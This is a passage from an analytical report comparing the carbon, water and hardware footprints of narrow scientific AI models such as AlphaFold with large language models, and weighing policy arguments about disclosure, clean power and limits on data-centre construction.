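Emissions also depend on when a job runs, because a grid's carbon intensity changes from hour to hour. In one of Mozafari's scenarios, a university group cuts its monthly emissions from 665 to 450 kg by running its jobs when the grid is cleaner, while using the same amount of electricity. Most protein predictions can wait a few hours, but a chat service has to answer at once. It can still send the request to a region with a cleaner grid.

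### Two ways to count the same electricity

Companies can report the emissions from their electricity use by two methods. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply them. The market-based method accounts for the electricity they have contracted to buy, so a company that buys certificates from a wind farm can count the matching amount of its own use as clean, even though its servers draw the same mix of power as others on the grid.

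The two methods give very different results for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* lists 15.1 million tonnes for 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. The gap is 15-fold in North America (11.7 million tonnes against 0.78 million), but the two figures are close in the Asia-Pacific region. Dividing Alphabet's company-wide emissions by its total energy use gives about 344 and 64 grams per kWh, so a 4 Wh protein prediction on its machines would emit 1.4 and 0.26 grams respectively.

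Current rules for market-based claims are loose. *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, from GHG Protocol, which writes the main corporate standard, gives the example of a building in California that matches its night-time electricity use with certificates for daytime generation in Texas. A proposed revision, described in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), would require companies to match their use with clean generation hour by hour and to keep reporting both location-based and market-based figures.

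One argument for the market-based method is that long-term contracts help developers finance new wind and solar farms. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that the company signed contracts for over 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025. However, Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* argues that the current rules do little to speed up the shift to clean power. Whichever side is right, a fair comparison between models needs the same method for both. If an LLM company reports market-based emissions and a university reports location-based ones, the LLM can look five times cleaner per kWh because of the accounting method alone.

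### Gas plants built for data centres

Connecting a large data centre to the US grid can take years, so many developers plan to generate their own power from gas. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports 189 GW of planned US gas capacity meant to power data centres directly, of which 16.9 GW is under construction.

Very little of this on-site capacity is running. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the tracking firm Cleanview, Thomas estimates that about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026. Thomas expects around 3 GW by the end of the year and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects are delayed.

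Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, estimate that 99 proposed gas plants with 126 GW of capacity would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year if they ran 60% of the time. That is a fifth of what the US power industry emits now. The plants would generate about 660 TWh a year, slightly more than the Berkeley laboratory's main estimate of the electricity all US data centres will use in 2030. Developers are therefore unlikely to build them all this decade, and Day and Chediak expect some of the projects to fall through.

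Electricity from these plants is usually dirtier than grid electricity. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, estimates about 740 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh for gas engines and 705 for simple turbines, which is 63 to 80% above the averages for the US and two large regional grids. Part of the difference is methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipelines and the engines themselves. Even without the leaks, gas engines and simple turbines emit 31 to 63% more than the grid because they turn gas into electricity inefficiently. More efficient gas plants and fuel cells come within 10% of the US average, but developers install them less often because of long waits for equipment.

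Hausfather found that on-site gas is no worse than the grid in only one of seven regions popular with developers, the area around Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal generates nearly 60% of the electricity. Elsewhere, the disadvantage of on-site gas is likely to grow, since grids add wind and solar power every year while a gas engine stays the same.

On-site gas makes the comparison worse for LLMs, because the largest training runs are the ones that need new power plants. The estimate of 154,000 tonnes for Grok 4's largely gas-powered training works out to about 500 grams per kWh. If simple turbines had supplied all the electricity, the total would be about 220,000 tonnes using Hausfather's figure, which includes methane.

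### Efficient and inefficient buildings

Large AI companies usually run more efficient data centers than universities do. Google's average PUE is 1.09, while the industry average is 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and new large sites often report 1.3 or less. Older studies of scientific computing, such as the one by Grealey and colleagues, assumed 1.67, which means the same computation would take 53% more electricity than at Google.

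Idle time can waste more electricity than cooling does. In Mozafari's university scenario, a machine with eight A100 GPUs does about 1,400 GPU-hours of work a month, a quarter of its capacity. It uses 1,900 kWh a month, or 2,660 kWh with a PUE of 1.4. With the PUE included, that is 1.9 kWh per GPU-hour for a chip rated at 0.4 kilowatts. Jean Zay keeps its newer H100s busy 88% of the time and uses 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour for a chip rated at 0.7 kilowatts. Relative to the rated power of its chips, the university machine uses 3.7 times as much electricity per GPU-hour.

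A narrow model loses part of its energy advantage on such a machine. Suppose a specialised text classifier needs a twentieth of an LLM's energy when both run on equally busy hardware. If the classifier ran on the university machine and the LLM on one as busy as Jean Zay, the classifier would need almost a fifth of the LLM's energy.

### Water at the data centre and at the power station

AI uses water in two places. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and many power stations evaporate water to cool their steam. Total consumption is:

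**water = electricity × (litres per kWh for cooling on site + litres per kWh at power stations)**

Published water figures differ widely, partly because many leave out the water consumed in generating electricity, which can exceed the water used on site. The Jean Zay supercomputer evaporates 0.07 litres per kWh on site, while French power generation consumes 0.86 litres per kWh. Léobet and colleagues attribute 76 cubic metres of on-site water to training Lucie. (Their rate of 0.07 litres per kWh gives only about 36 cubic metres. The published figure is higher because they assigned the run a share of the whole supercomputer's water, not just that of the part it used.) Generating the electricity would add about 450 cubic metres, which the 76 does not include.

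The Texas data centre where the Allen Institute for AI developed its Olmo 3 models recirculates its cooling water and consumes none. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* estimates that developing the models still consumed 15,887 cubic metres of water, nearly all of it at power stations, at a rate of 1.29 litres per kWh.

Operators also define water use differently. Withdrawal is the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Alphabet withdrew 14.7 billion US gallons in 2025 and consumed 10.9 billion, or about 0.9 litres per kWh. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that thirteen of the twenty largest operators report both PUE and on-site water. Some of them report withdrawal, some report consumption, and some don't specify.

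Cutting on-site water use can increase electricity use, because evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air conditioning. A site that uses little water may therefore have a higher PUE and cause more water to evaporate at power stations.

On the same site, water use is proportional to electricity use, so the two kinds of model rank the same way on both. At a total of 2 litres per kWh, a protein prediction with the fastest software consumes about 8 millilitres of water and a short chat answer about 0.6. Taking a litre of water does more harm in a desert than beside a large river.

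### Making the hardware

Embodied emissions, which come from making the equipment, are a larger share of the footprint where electricity is clean. Léobet and colleagues estimate that making the H100 section of Jean Zay emitted 2,169 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Only about 240 tonnes came from the GPUs, and the rest came from the computers that house them, the storage, the cooling system and the power supply. Spread over the equipment's lifetime, with refrigerant leaks and backup diesel added, this comes to 194 tonnes a year, or 46% of the footprint. Electricity accounts for the other 224 tonnes.

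For Olmo 3, developed mostly on Texas electricity at 332 grams per kWh, hardware made up only 172 of 4,251 tonnes, or 4%. The share also depends on how long the machines last. Léobet and colleagues assume that Jean Zay's computers last ten years, while the Olmo 3 estimate uses four years for GPUs. If Jean Zay's computers lasted four years, its hardware share would rise to about 58%.

Jean Zay's figures imply about 17 grams of embodied emissions per GPU-hour. A protein prediction that occupies a GPU for 16 seconds would then account for about 0.08 grams, which is twice the emissions from its electricity in Montréal but only 2% of those on the coal-heavy grid. Including the hardware reduces the difference in emissions between the two grids from 88-fold to about 30-fold. A GPU that works a quarter of the time has more than three times the embodied emissions per hour of work of Jean Zay's GPUs,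 which again raises the footprint of narrow models run on little-used machines.

Hardware also accounts for a large share of emissions at the companies that run LLMs. Alphabet's capital goods, mainly servers and buildings, produced nearly 9 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. That is three times its market-based electricity emissions, but 40% less than its location-based ones. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* shows the balance shifting towards the supply chain.

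### Mistral's life-cycle study

The fullest public account of one commercial LLM comes from the French company Mistral, which studied its Large 2 model with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Two other consultancies reviewed the work. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives two sets of figures:

| | Training and 18 months of use | One 400-token answer |
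|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water consumed | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL |
| Depletion of minerals | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

The total is about 5,200 times the emissions of AlphaFold 2's final training run, but unlike the AlphaFold figure, it includes use and hardware. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so the 18 months up to January 2025 can't all be use of that model and probably include development or earlier models.

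Per-prompt energy figures like Google's 0.24 Wh measure electricity used in the data centre. Mistral's per-answer figures also include server manufacturing and use location-based emissions, but exclude training and the user's own device. By Mistral's count, an answer emits nearly as much as predicting one protein structure with the fastest software.

At 400 grams per kWh, a 0.3 Wh answer would emit 0.12 grams, a tenth of Mistral's figure. Most of the gap must come from a model or service that uses more electricity per answer, because the wider boundary adds too little to explain it. A blog post named after the study, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Willison, 2025), reproduces its breakdown by stage. Making the hardware caused 11% of the emissions, while running the servers for training and inference caused 85.5%. If manufacture has a similar share per answer,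 removing it still leaves about 1 gram.

Mistral reports 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 mL of water per answer but no electricity figure, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. At 400 grams of CO2e per kWh, the answer would have used about 3 Wh, and its water use would be 16 litres per kWh, over ten times the Texas power-station rate. On French electricity, water use would be normal, at under 1 litre per kWh, but the answer would have used about 50 Wh. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's on-site figure of 0.26 mL per prompt, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much of that gap comes from differences in what they count.

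The mineral figure measures how much a product depletes scarce resources, expressed as an equivalent amount of the metal antimony. One kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, so the 660 kg total equals the depletion from mining about 280 kg of gold. Manufacturing the hardware accounted for 61% of the total. The figure excludes the pollution and waste that mines produce. Mistral had to approximate the hardware data because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into a GPU.

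### Effects on the neighbours

Data centres are concentrated in certain areas, which national averages don't show. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that very large data centres take 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four US states. When demand in one area grows quickly, utilities need new power lines and plants, and other customers may pay for part of them. Martos says that the gas projects that go ahead are pushing up electricity prices. Google says it pays for all the electricity it uses and contributes to shared grid infrastructure.

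The clearest case of on-site power is xAI's Colossus complex near Memphis, Tennessee. Thomas counts 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines operating there, about three quarters of all the on-site capacity running at US data centres. Many of the turbines arrived as temporary mobile units. If the turbines ran 60% of the time, they would emit about 5.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, based on Hausfather's figure for simple turbines. Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and carbon figures leave out this harm to people living nearby.

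Scientific models have not needed anything on this scale. Jean Zay, which serves researchers across France, draws 2.5 megawatts on average, about 1/600 of the turbines' capacity. Its waste heat warms the equivalent of about 1,500 new homes.

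## The environmental case for and against deploying AI

Many disagreements about AI's environmental impact come from counting different things. Critics of LLMs usually count training or total electricity, which are very large, while defenders of chatbots count the energy per prompt, which is very small. Both figures are roughly right. The claim that AI will cut more emissions than it causes has weaker support, because few of the savings its supporters list have been measured. Most of those savings also come from kinds of AI other than chatbots.

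### Prefer narrow models

In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Karen Hao says she objects to Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs approach", not to all AI. She wants more task-specific models trained on small, carefully chosen datasets, and AlphaFold is her main example. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, a TechCrunch article from September 2025, she says AlphaFold avoids "colossal environmental harms" because its training used much less infrastructure. She also told the climate news outlet Drilled that task-specific systems often "cost extremely small amounts of energy to develop".

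Hao is right about AlphaFold 2's training, which took less than a five-thousandth of the energy that GPT-4's did. Her description doesn't fit every narrow model, since training the protein language model ESMC may have used nearly as much electricity as training GPT-3. It also leaves out the energy used to run models after training. Predicting a protein structure usually takes more energy than answering a chat prompt, and AlphaFold's total is small mainly because the number of structures scientists need is far smaller than the number of prompts the public sends.

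Another of Hao's examples is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said it had trained a leading model for about $6 million when OpenAI was spending hundreds of millions. The $6 million covers only the final training run, so the real gap is smaller. The example supports Hao's objection to scale, but it also shows that developers can cut training energy without specialising, because DeepSeek's model is a general-purpose LLM.

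In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) dispute the assumptions that larger scale drives progress in AI and that every interesting problem needs a large model. On six kinds of task, including medical imaging and text comprehension, they find that accuracy levels off as models grow, and that models of similar size differ in accuracy as much as models of different sizes do. In one medical study they cite, a simple statistical formula predicted the outcome for epilepsy patients as well as a neural network did. In another study, a robot learned household tasks with a vision network of only 11 million parameters.

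These examples are most convincing where data is scarce and the task is clearly defined, and they are weaker evidence about open-ended work. In the German Environment Agency's tests, LLMs were more accurate than the specialised classifiers on all four public datasets. In 2026, general models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is sometimes useful but argue that researchers give it too much attention.

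The International Science Council's paper also favours smaller models. Albornoz and Norori contrast "Red AI", which pursues accuracy however much computing it takes, with "Green AI", which counts efficiency as part of quality. However, they use AlphaFold as a warning about the "steep environmental costs" of scientific breakthroughs, because they attribute to it a footprint that almost certainly belongs to ESMFold. With the correct figure, AlphaFold supports their recommendation. They also argue that small models suit researchers with little money or unreliable electricity, and one of their case studies is InkubaLM, a small language model for African languages.

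The main reply is that the two kinds of model do different jobs. AlphaFold can't draft a letter, and shutting down ChatGPT wouldn't give laboratories more protein structures. This defeats the argument only if its supporters want to replace one kind directly with the other. Hao's claim is about where society should put its "energy, time and talent", as she told Scientific American. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, makes a related point about climate-friendly AI and energy-hungry AI: "We can have the former without the latter". The electricity figures support him, since all the scientific jobs that researchers have described publicly would together use less than 10 GWh a year, a constant draw of about one megawatt.

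Spending on LLMs may take resources away from narrow models. Google DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team, and Sarah Myers West, quoted by the AI Now Institute, argues that the industry chose large models partly because cloud companies dominate AI research and can afford them. But this spending has also paid for faster chips and software that protein researchers now use, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

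The astrophysicist Shirley Ho argues in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) that specialised systems like AlphaFold leave science divided into separate fields, and she proposes one large model that learns from many of them. Such a model could replace many separate training runs. If it took as much energy to train as GPT-3, it would have to replace about 140 runs the size of AlphaFold 2's to save energy.

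### Personal use is negligible

Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, said in May 2025 that she had stopped worrying about the footprint of chatbot use, adding "I think you should too" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*). In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley gives a "resounding and conclusive" no to the question of whether people should boycott or limit ChatGPT for the climate's sake. He calls discouraging chatbot use a pointless distraction for the climate movement.

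For chat, the numbers support them. The table compares three users over a year, using a carbon intensity of about 550 grams per kWh. That figure, which Hunner (2026) adopts from Masley, is 370 grams plus 48% because data centres tend to run on dirtier electricity. The driving column assumes a petrol car that emits 400 grams per mile. All the figures exclude training.

| User | Electricity per year | Share of average US use per person | Emissions | Equivalent driving |
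|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chat prompts a day | 1.1 kWh | 0.01% | 0.6 kg | 1.5 miles |
| Couch, 230 working days with coding agents | 300 kWh | 2.4% | 165 kg | 410 miles |
| Hausfather, eight-week rate kept up all year | 1,100 kWh | 8.7% | 600 kg | 1,500 miles |

The argument is weaker for heavy users of agents. As the last two rows show, agents make their personal footprint noticeable, although other choices matter more. Couch agrees with Ritchie and Masley about chatbots, and says he could reduce his footprint more by driving a couple of miles less a week or skipping one flight a year. But he calls himself an "extreme power user", Ritchie's phrase, and he needed a separate estimate for his agents. By the figures above, his agents emit as much as driving eight miles a week. Hausfather's emit as much as driving 29, which is still less than many estimates for a return flight across the Atlantic.

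Masley also argues, in a passage Taylor-Watt quotes, that AI's energy demand would not change noticeably even if everyone gave up chatbots. This is correct for the energy used to answer prompts, since chat accounts for under 1% of AI's electricity. It is less certain for training. Companies train new models partly because they expect people to use them, and one run like Grok 4's uses almost three times as much electricity as a year of chat at a billion prompts a day. If everyone stopped for good, developers might train fewer models, though one person stopping would not have that effect.

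Other critics reply that personal footprints are the wrong measure. Prospect argues that the effects are easier to understand in aggregate, and points to a five-to-seven-year wait for new gas turbines and the planned restart of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply Microsoft. Hausfather's article in The Climate Brink notes that the reassuring figures for single prompts seem hard to reconcile with forecasts that data centres will use around 12% of US electricity by 2030. The prompt figures and the forecasts are consistent once agents, training and other data centre work are included.

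The two sides mostly agree about what individuals should do. Innes tells academics to direct their concern where it can make the biggest difference and to demand accountability from developers (*Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact*, Times Higher Education). Employers can also influence energy use by deciding which models their programmers use and whether agents start a fresh session for each task. A company with 1,000 programmers who work as Couch does would use about 300 MWh a year, enough to train AlphaFold 2 more than 30 times.

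### AI will cut more emissions than it causes

The IEA estimates in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings would cut CO2 emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions and several times what it expects data centres to emit. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) estimate larger savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They put the extra emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

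These potential savings depend on companies adopting the tools and, according to the IEA, on governments and industry creating the right conditions. AI's emissions are already happening. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, cited in *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), estimates that AI emitted 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Estimates of AI's electricity use that year, 73 to 155 TWh, give a similar range of 35 to 74 million tonnes at a global average of 475 grams of CO2 per kWh.

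The IEA's estimate of the potential saving is therefore at least 17 times AI's 2025 emissions. Achieving a twentieth of that saving, or 70 million tonnes, would offset most or all of those emissions, though AI's footprint will be larger by 2035. The environmental case for deploying AI depends on how much of the potential saving people achieve, and on whether the AI systems that reduce emissions are the same ones that cause them.

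Joshi, an energy analyst, examined the second question. He collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions from eight documents: two chapters of the IEA report, the study by Stern and colleagues, a *Nature* comment by a Microsoft director, three other Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. He sorted the claims by type of AI and by the evidence behind them.

Joshi classed 150 of the claims, or 97%, as involving "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast wind power or detect forest regrowth in satellite images. Only four involved consumer generative AI, his term for tools like ChatGPT that produce text or images for the public. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is a claim about productivity, not emissions.

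The evidence was weak for both types. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, while 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited other sources such as news media, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi traced a claim in the IEA report that AI can avoid up to half of construction material waste to the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no data. Google had repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. He traced that figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which extrapolated it from experience with clients.

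Joshi also objects to Google's claim that its Solar API, a mapping tool for rooftop solar panels, helped partners cut 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024 while its computing emitted about 1,000. The 6 million tonnes are everything the panels avoided, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. A fair estimate has to subtract those:

**net saving = emissions avoided only because of the AI − emissions from the AI − emissions from any extra activity it causes**

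If the tool was decisive for just 1% of the installations, it would have avoided 60,000 tonnes, still 60 times its own emissions. Google's figure could therefore be a hundred times too high and the tool would still be a good use of electricity. The last term in the formula can be important in other cases. Joshi notes that oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel, and the emissions from that fuel belong in any global total.

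His method has limits. He counted claims rather than tonnes, so one large claim could outweigh a hundred small ones. His "traditional" category includes narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on reports from the UN's climate panel, which most people would call a language model. It also includes 17 claims about an unclear type of AI. Moving all 17 into the consumer category would raise that category's share only to 14%, so the main result would hold. He did not examine the mathematical models behind the IEA's and Stern's totals, and his documents date from 2025 or earlier, before agents were in wide use.

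Joshi is also not neutral. Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S. supported the work, according to *NEW REPORT*, his announcement of it (Joshi, 2026). The companies defend their methodology, according to The National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. However, Joshi published his full list of claims, so anyone can re-sort them.

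His central point holds even if the savings are real. The savings from a wind forecast can justify the electricity that the forecasting model uses, but not the electricity that a chatbot uses. Joshi cites projections by the equipment company Schneider Electric that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030, which would leave traditional AI with 7 to 14% of the total. Much of that would go to commercial work such as fraud detection, so the share that helps the climate would be smaller still. Savings could still justify the electricity that LLMs use if LLMs produced some of those savings, for example by helping engineers design better batteries, but none of the eight documents contains a verified case.

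### Benefit per kilowatt-hour

The fairest way to compare AlphaFold with an LLM would be to divide each model's benefit by its electricity use, but this requires measuring both benefits in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice, though it leaves out much of what matters.

John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, offered two useful numbers on Google DeepMind's podcast. According to StationLM, a website with notes on podcasts, he said that a protein structure costs about $100,000 to determine and that AlphaFold had made the whole effort "10% faster overall". Laboratories add roughly 15,000 structures a year to the public archive. If "10% faster" means 10% more structures for the same money, the gain is about 1,500 structures, worth $150 million a year. Predicting the structures in the AlphaFold database would take about 4.3 GWh with ColabFold, so one year's benefit comes to:

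$150 million ÷ 4.3 million kWh = about $35 per kWh

With the original software, which needs 120 to 235 GWh, the result would be about $1 per kWh. Both figures depend on a remark in a podcast, and they leave out drug discovery and the biology that laboratories could not have done without the predictions, which may be worth far more.

For LLMs, the closest equivalent measure of benefit is what people pay. Couch paid about $13 for each kWh his coding agents used. At 0.3 to 0.7 Wh, a chat prompt would have to be worth 1 to 2.5 cents to its sender to match AlphaFold's $35 per kWh. Many prompts are probably worth that much, and many are worth nothing. Payment also leaves out harm to other people. Hao points out that AlphaFold causes no mental health crises and needs nobody to screen toxic text. A full comparison would subtract such harms from the benefit of LLMs.

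Science is a growing part of LLM use. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues reported in *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) that one in three postdoctoral researchers used LLMs for literature reviews, coding and editing. In 2026 LLMs moved well beyond assistance, especially in mathematics. Companies haven't published how much energy a proof takes, but a rough estimate is possible. A model that used 100 million tokens to find a proof would consume 3 to 25 kWh, at the 30 to 250 Wh per million tokens estimated for coding agents. Even a hundred times as many tokens would take at most 2,500 kWh, about a quarter of the energy of AlphaFold 2's final training run. The value of a theorem that mathematicians had sought for decades can't be measured in money, but proving one seems a worthwhile use of that much electricity.

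Averages for whole models therefore hide most of the variation in benefit between uses. The best uses of an LLM may do as much good per kWh as AlphaFold, and a predicted protein structure does no good if nobody looks at it.

### How separate are the two kinds?

Hao compares the word "AI" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets, and says that the benefits of the bicycle don't justify building the rocket. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly complains that people apply the term "AI" to unrelated technologies, including protein structure prediction, chess programs and machine translation.

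Comparing narrow models to bicycles and LLMs to rockets works well for training energy, but the two kinds of model share hardware, developers and methods. AlphaFold and LLMs run on the same GPUs and TPUs, and Google DeepMind builds both AlphaFold and Gemini. Protein language models such as ESMC also share their training method with LLMs. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind describes the next step in AI for science as a move from systems like AlphaFold to agents that propose their own hypotheses. These agents run on LLMs and use narrow models as tools. One such agent reran AlphaFold 3 to improve its predictions.

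A policy that favours "narrow AI" would have to decide how to treat a system that calls several models. Measuring the total energy used for a task, across all the models involved, avoids this problem.

### What each argument would justify

Nearly everyone in this debate supports **energy disclosure**, because each argument depends on numbers that companies do not publish. Willison (2026) complained in February that the major AI laboratories still refused to quantify their energy use fully, and that even Mistral's study did not separate training from inference. Joshi points out that Google can calculate the footprint of one prompt, so it could publish an approximate total for all of them. The most useful figures would be totals for training and for inference, and the mean energy per token.

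The main rule in force is the EU's AI Act. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as when the European Commission could start enforcing them. Developers must document energy figures, which regulators can request but the public can't see.

**Choosing a model to fit the task** follows from Varoquaux and colleagues' argument. As with sorting text, the savings add up only where a company runs the same task very often. Asking the public to use smaller chatbots would save little because chat uses so little energy in total. Research funders can also apply the principle. Albornoz and Norori report that the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, is adding environmental considerations to its funding requirements.

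**Clean power for data centres** reduces the harm from both kinds of model without requiring anyone to judge which uses of AI are worthwhile. It supports the claim that AI will save more than it emits better than any other measure, because it cuts AI's emissions without reducing its benefits. Joshi argues that wind turbines, solar panels and batteries used for data centres can't replace fossil fuels elsewhere. Hao says that data centres run day and night, so they can't rely on renewables alone without much more storage, which is why companies keep turning to nuclear power. Requiring data centres to match each hour's electricity use with new clean generation would partly address both objections.

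**Limits on construction** need the strongest justification, and only an argument about total energy use can provide it. According to Hao, Sam Altman wants OpenAI alone to have 250 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2033. At full power all year, that capacity would use about 2,200 TWh, more than four times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. A cap would hardly constrain AlphaFold or weather models, which need little power, but it would affect LLMs that scientists now rely on and data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Developers might also move to countries with dirtier electricity. Requiring new data centres to bring their own clean electricity supply would avoid most of those problems. An outright limit makes more sense where the local grid or water supply can't meet the demand.

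The preference for narrow models most clearly justifies public funding for scientific models. The electricity for AlphaFold 2's final training run would cost about $900 at 10 cents per kWh. At Jumper's estimate of $100,000 each, the roughly 100,000 protein structures it learned from cost about $10 billion, much of it public money. Other fields lack a comparable archive of data, so a government that wants more such models would get further by paying for experiments than by subsidising computing.

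One way to pay for narrow scientific models is blended finance, which combines public and private money. Existential Hope's *How tech can earn public trust* points to a proposal for this, with AlphaFold as its main case. The proposal's other examples include ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, and advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a product, such as a vaccine, if someone develops it.
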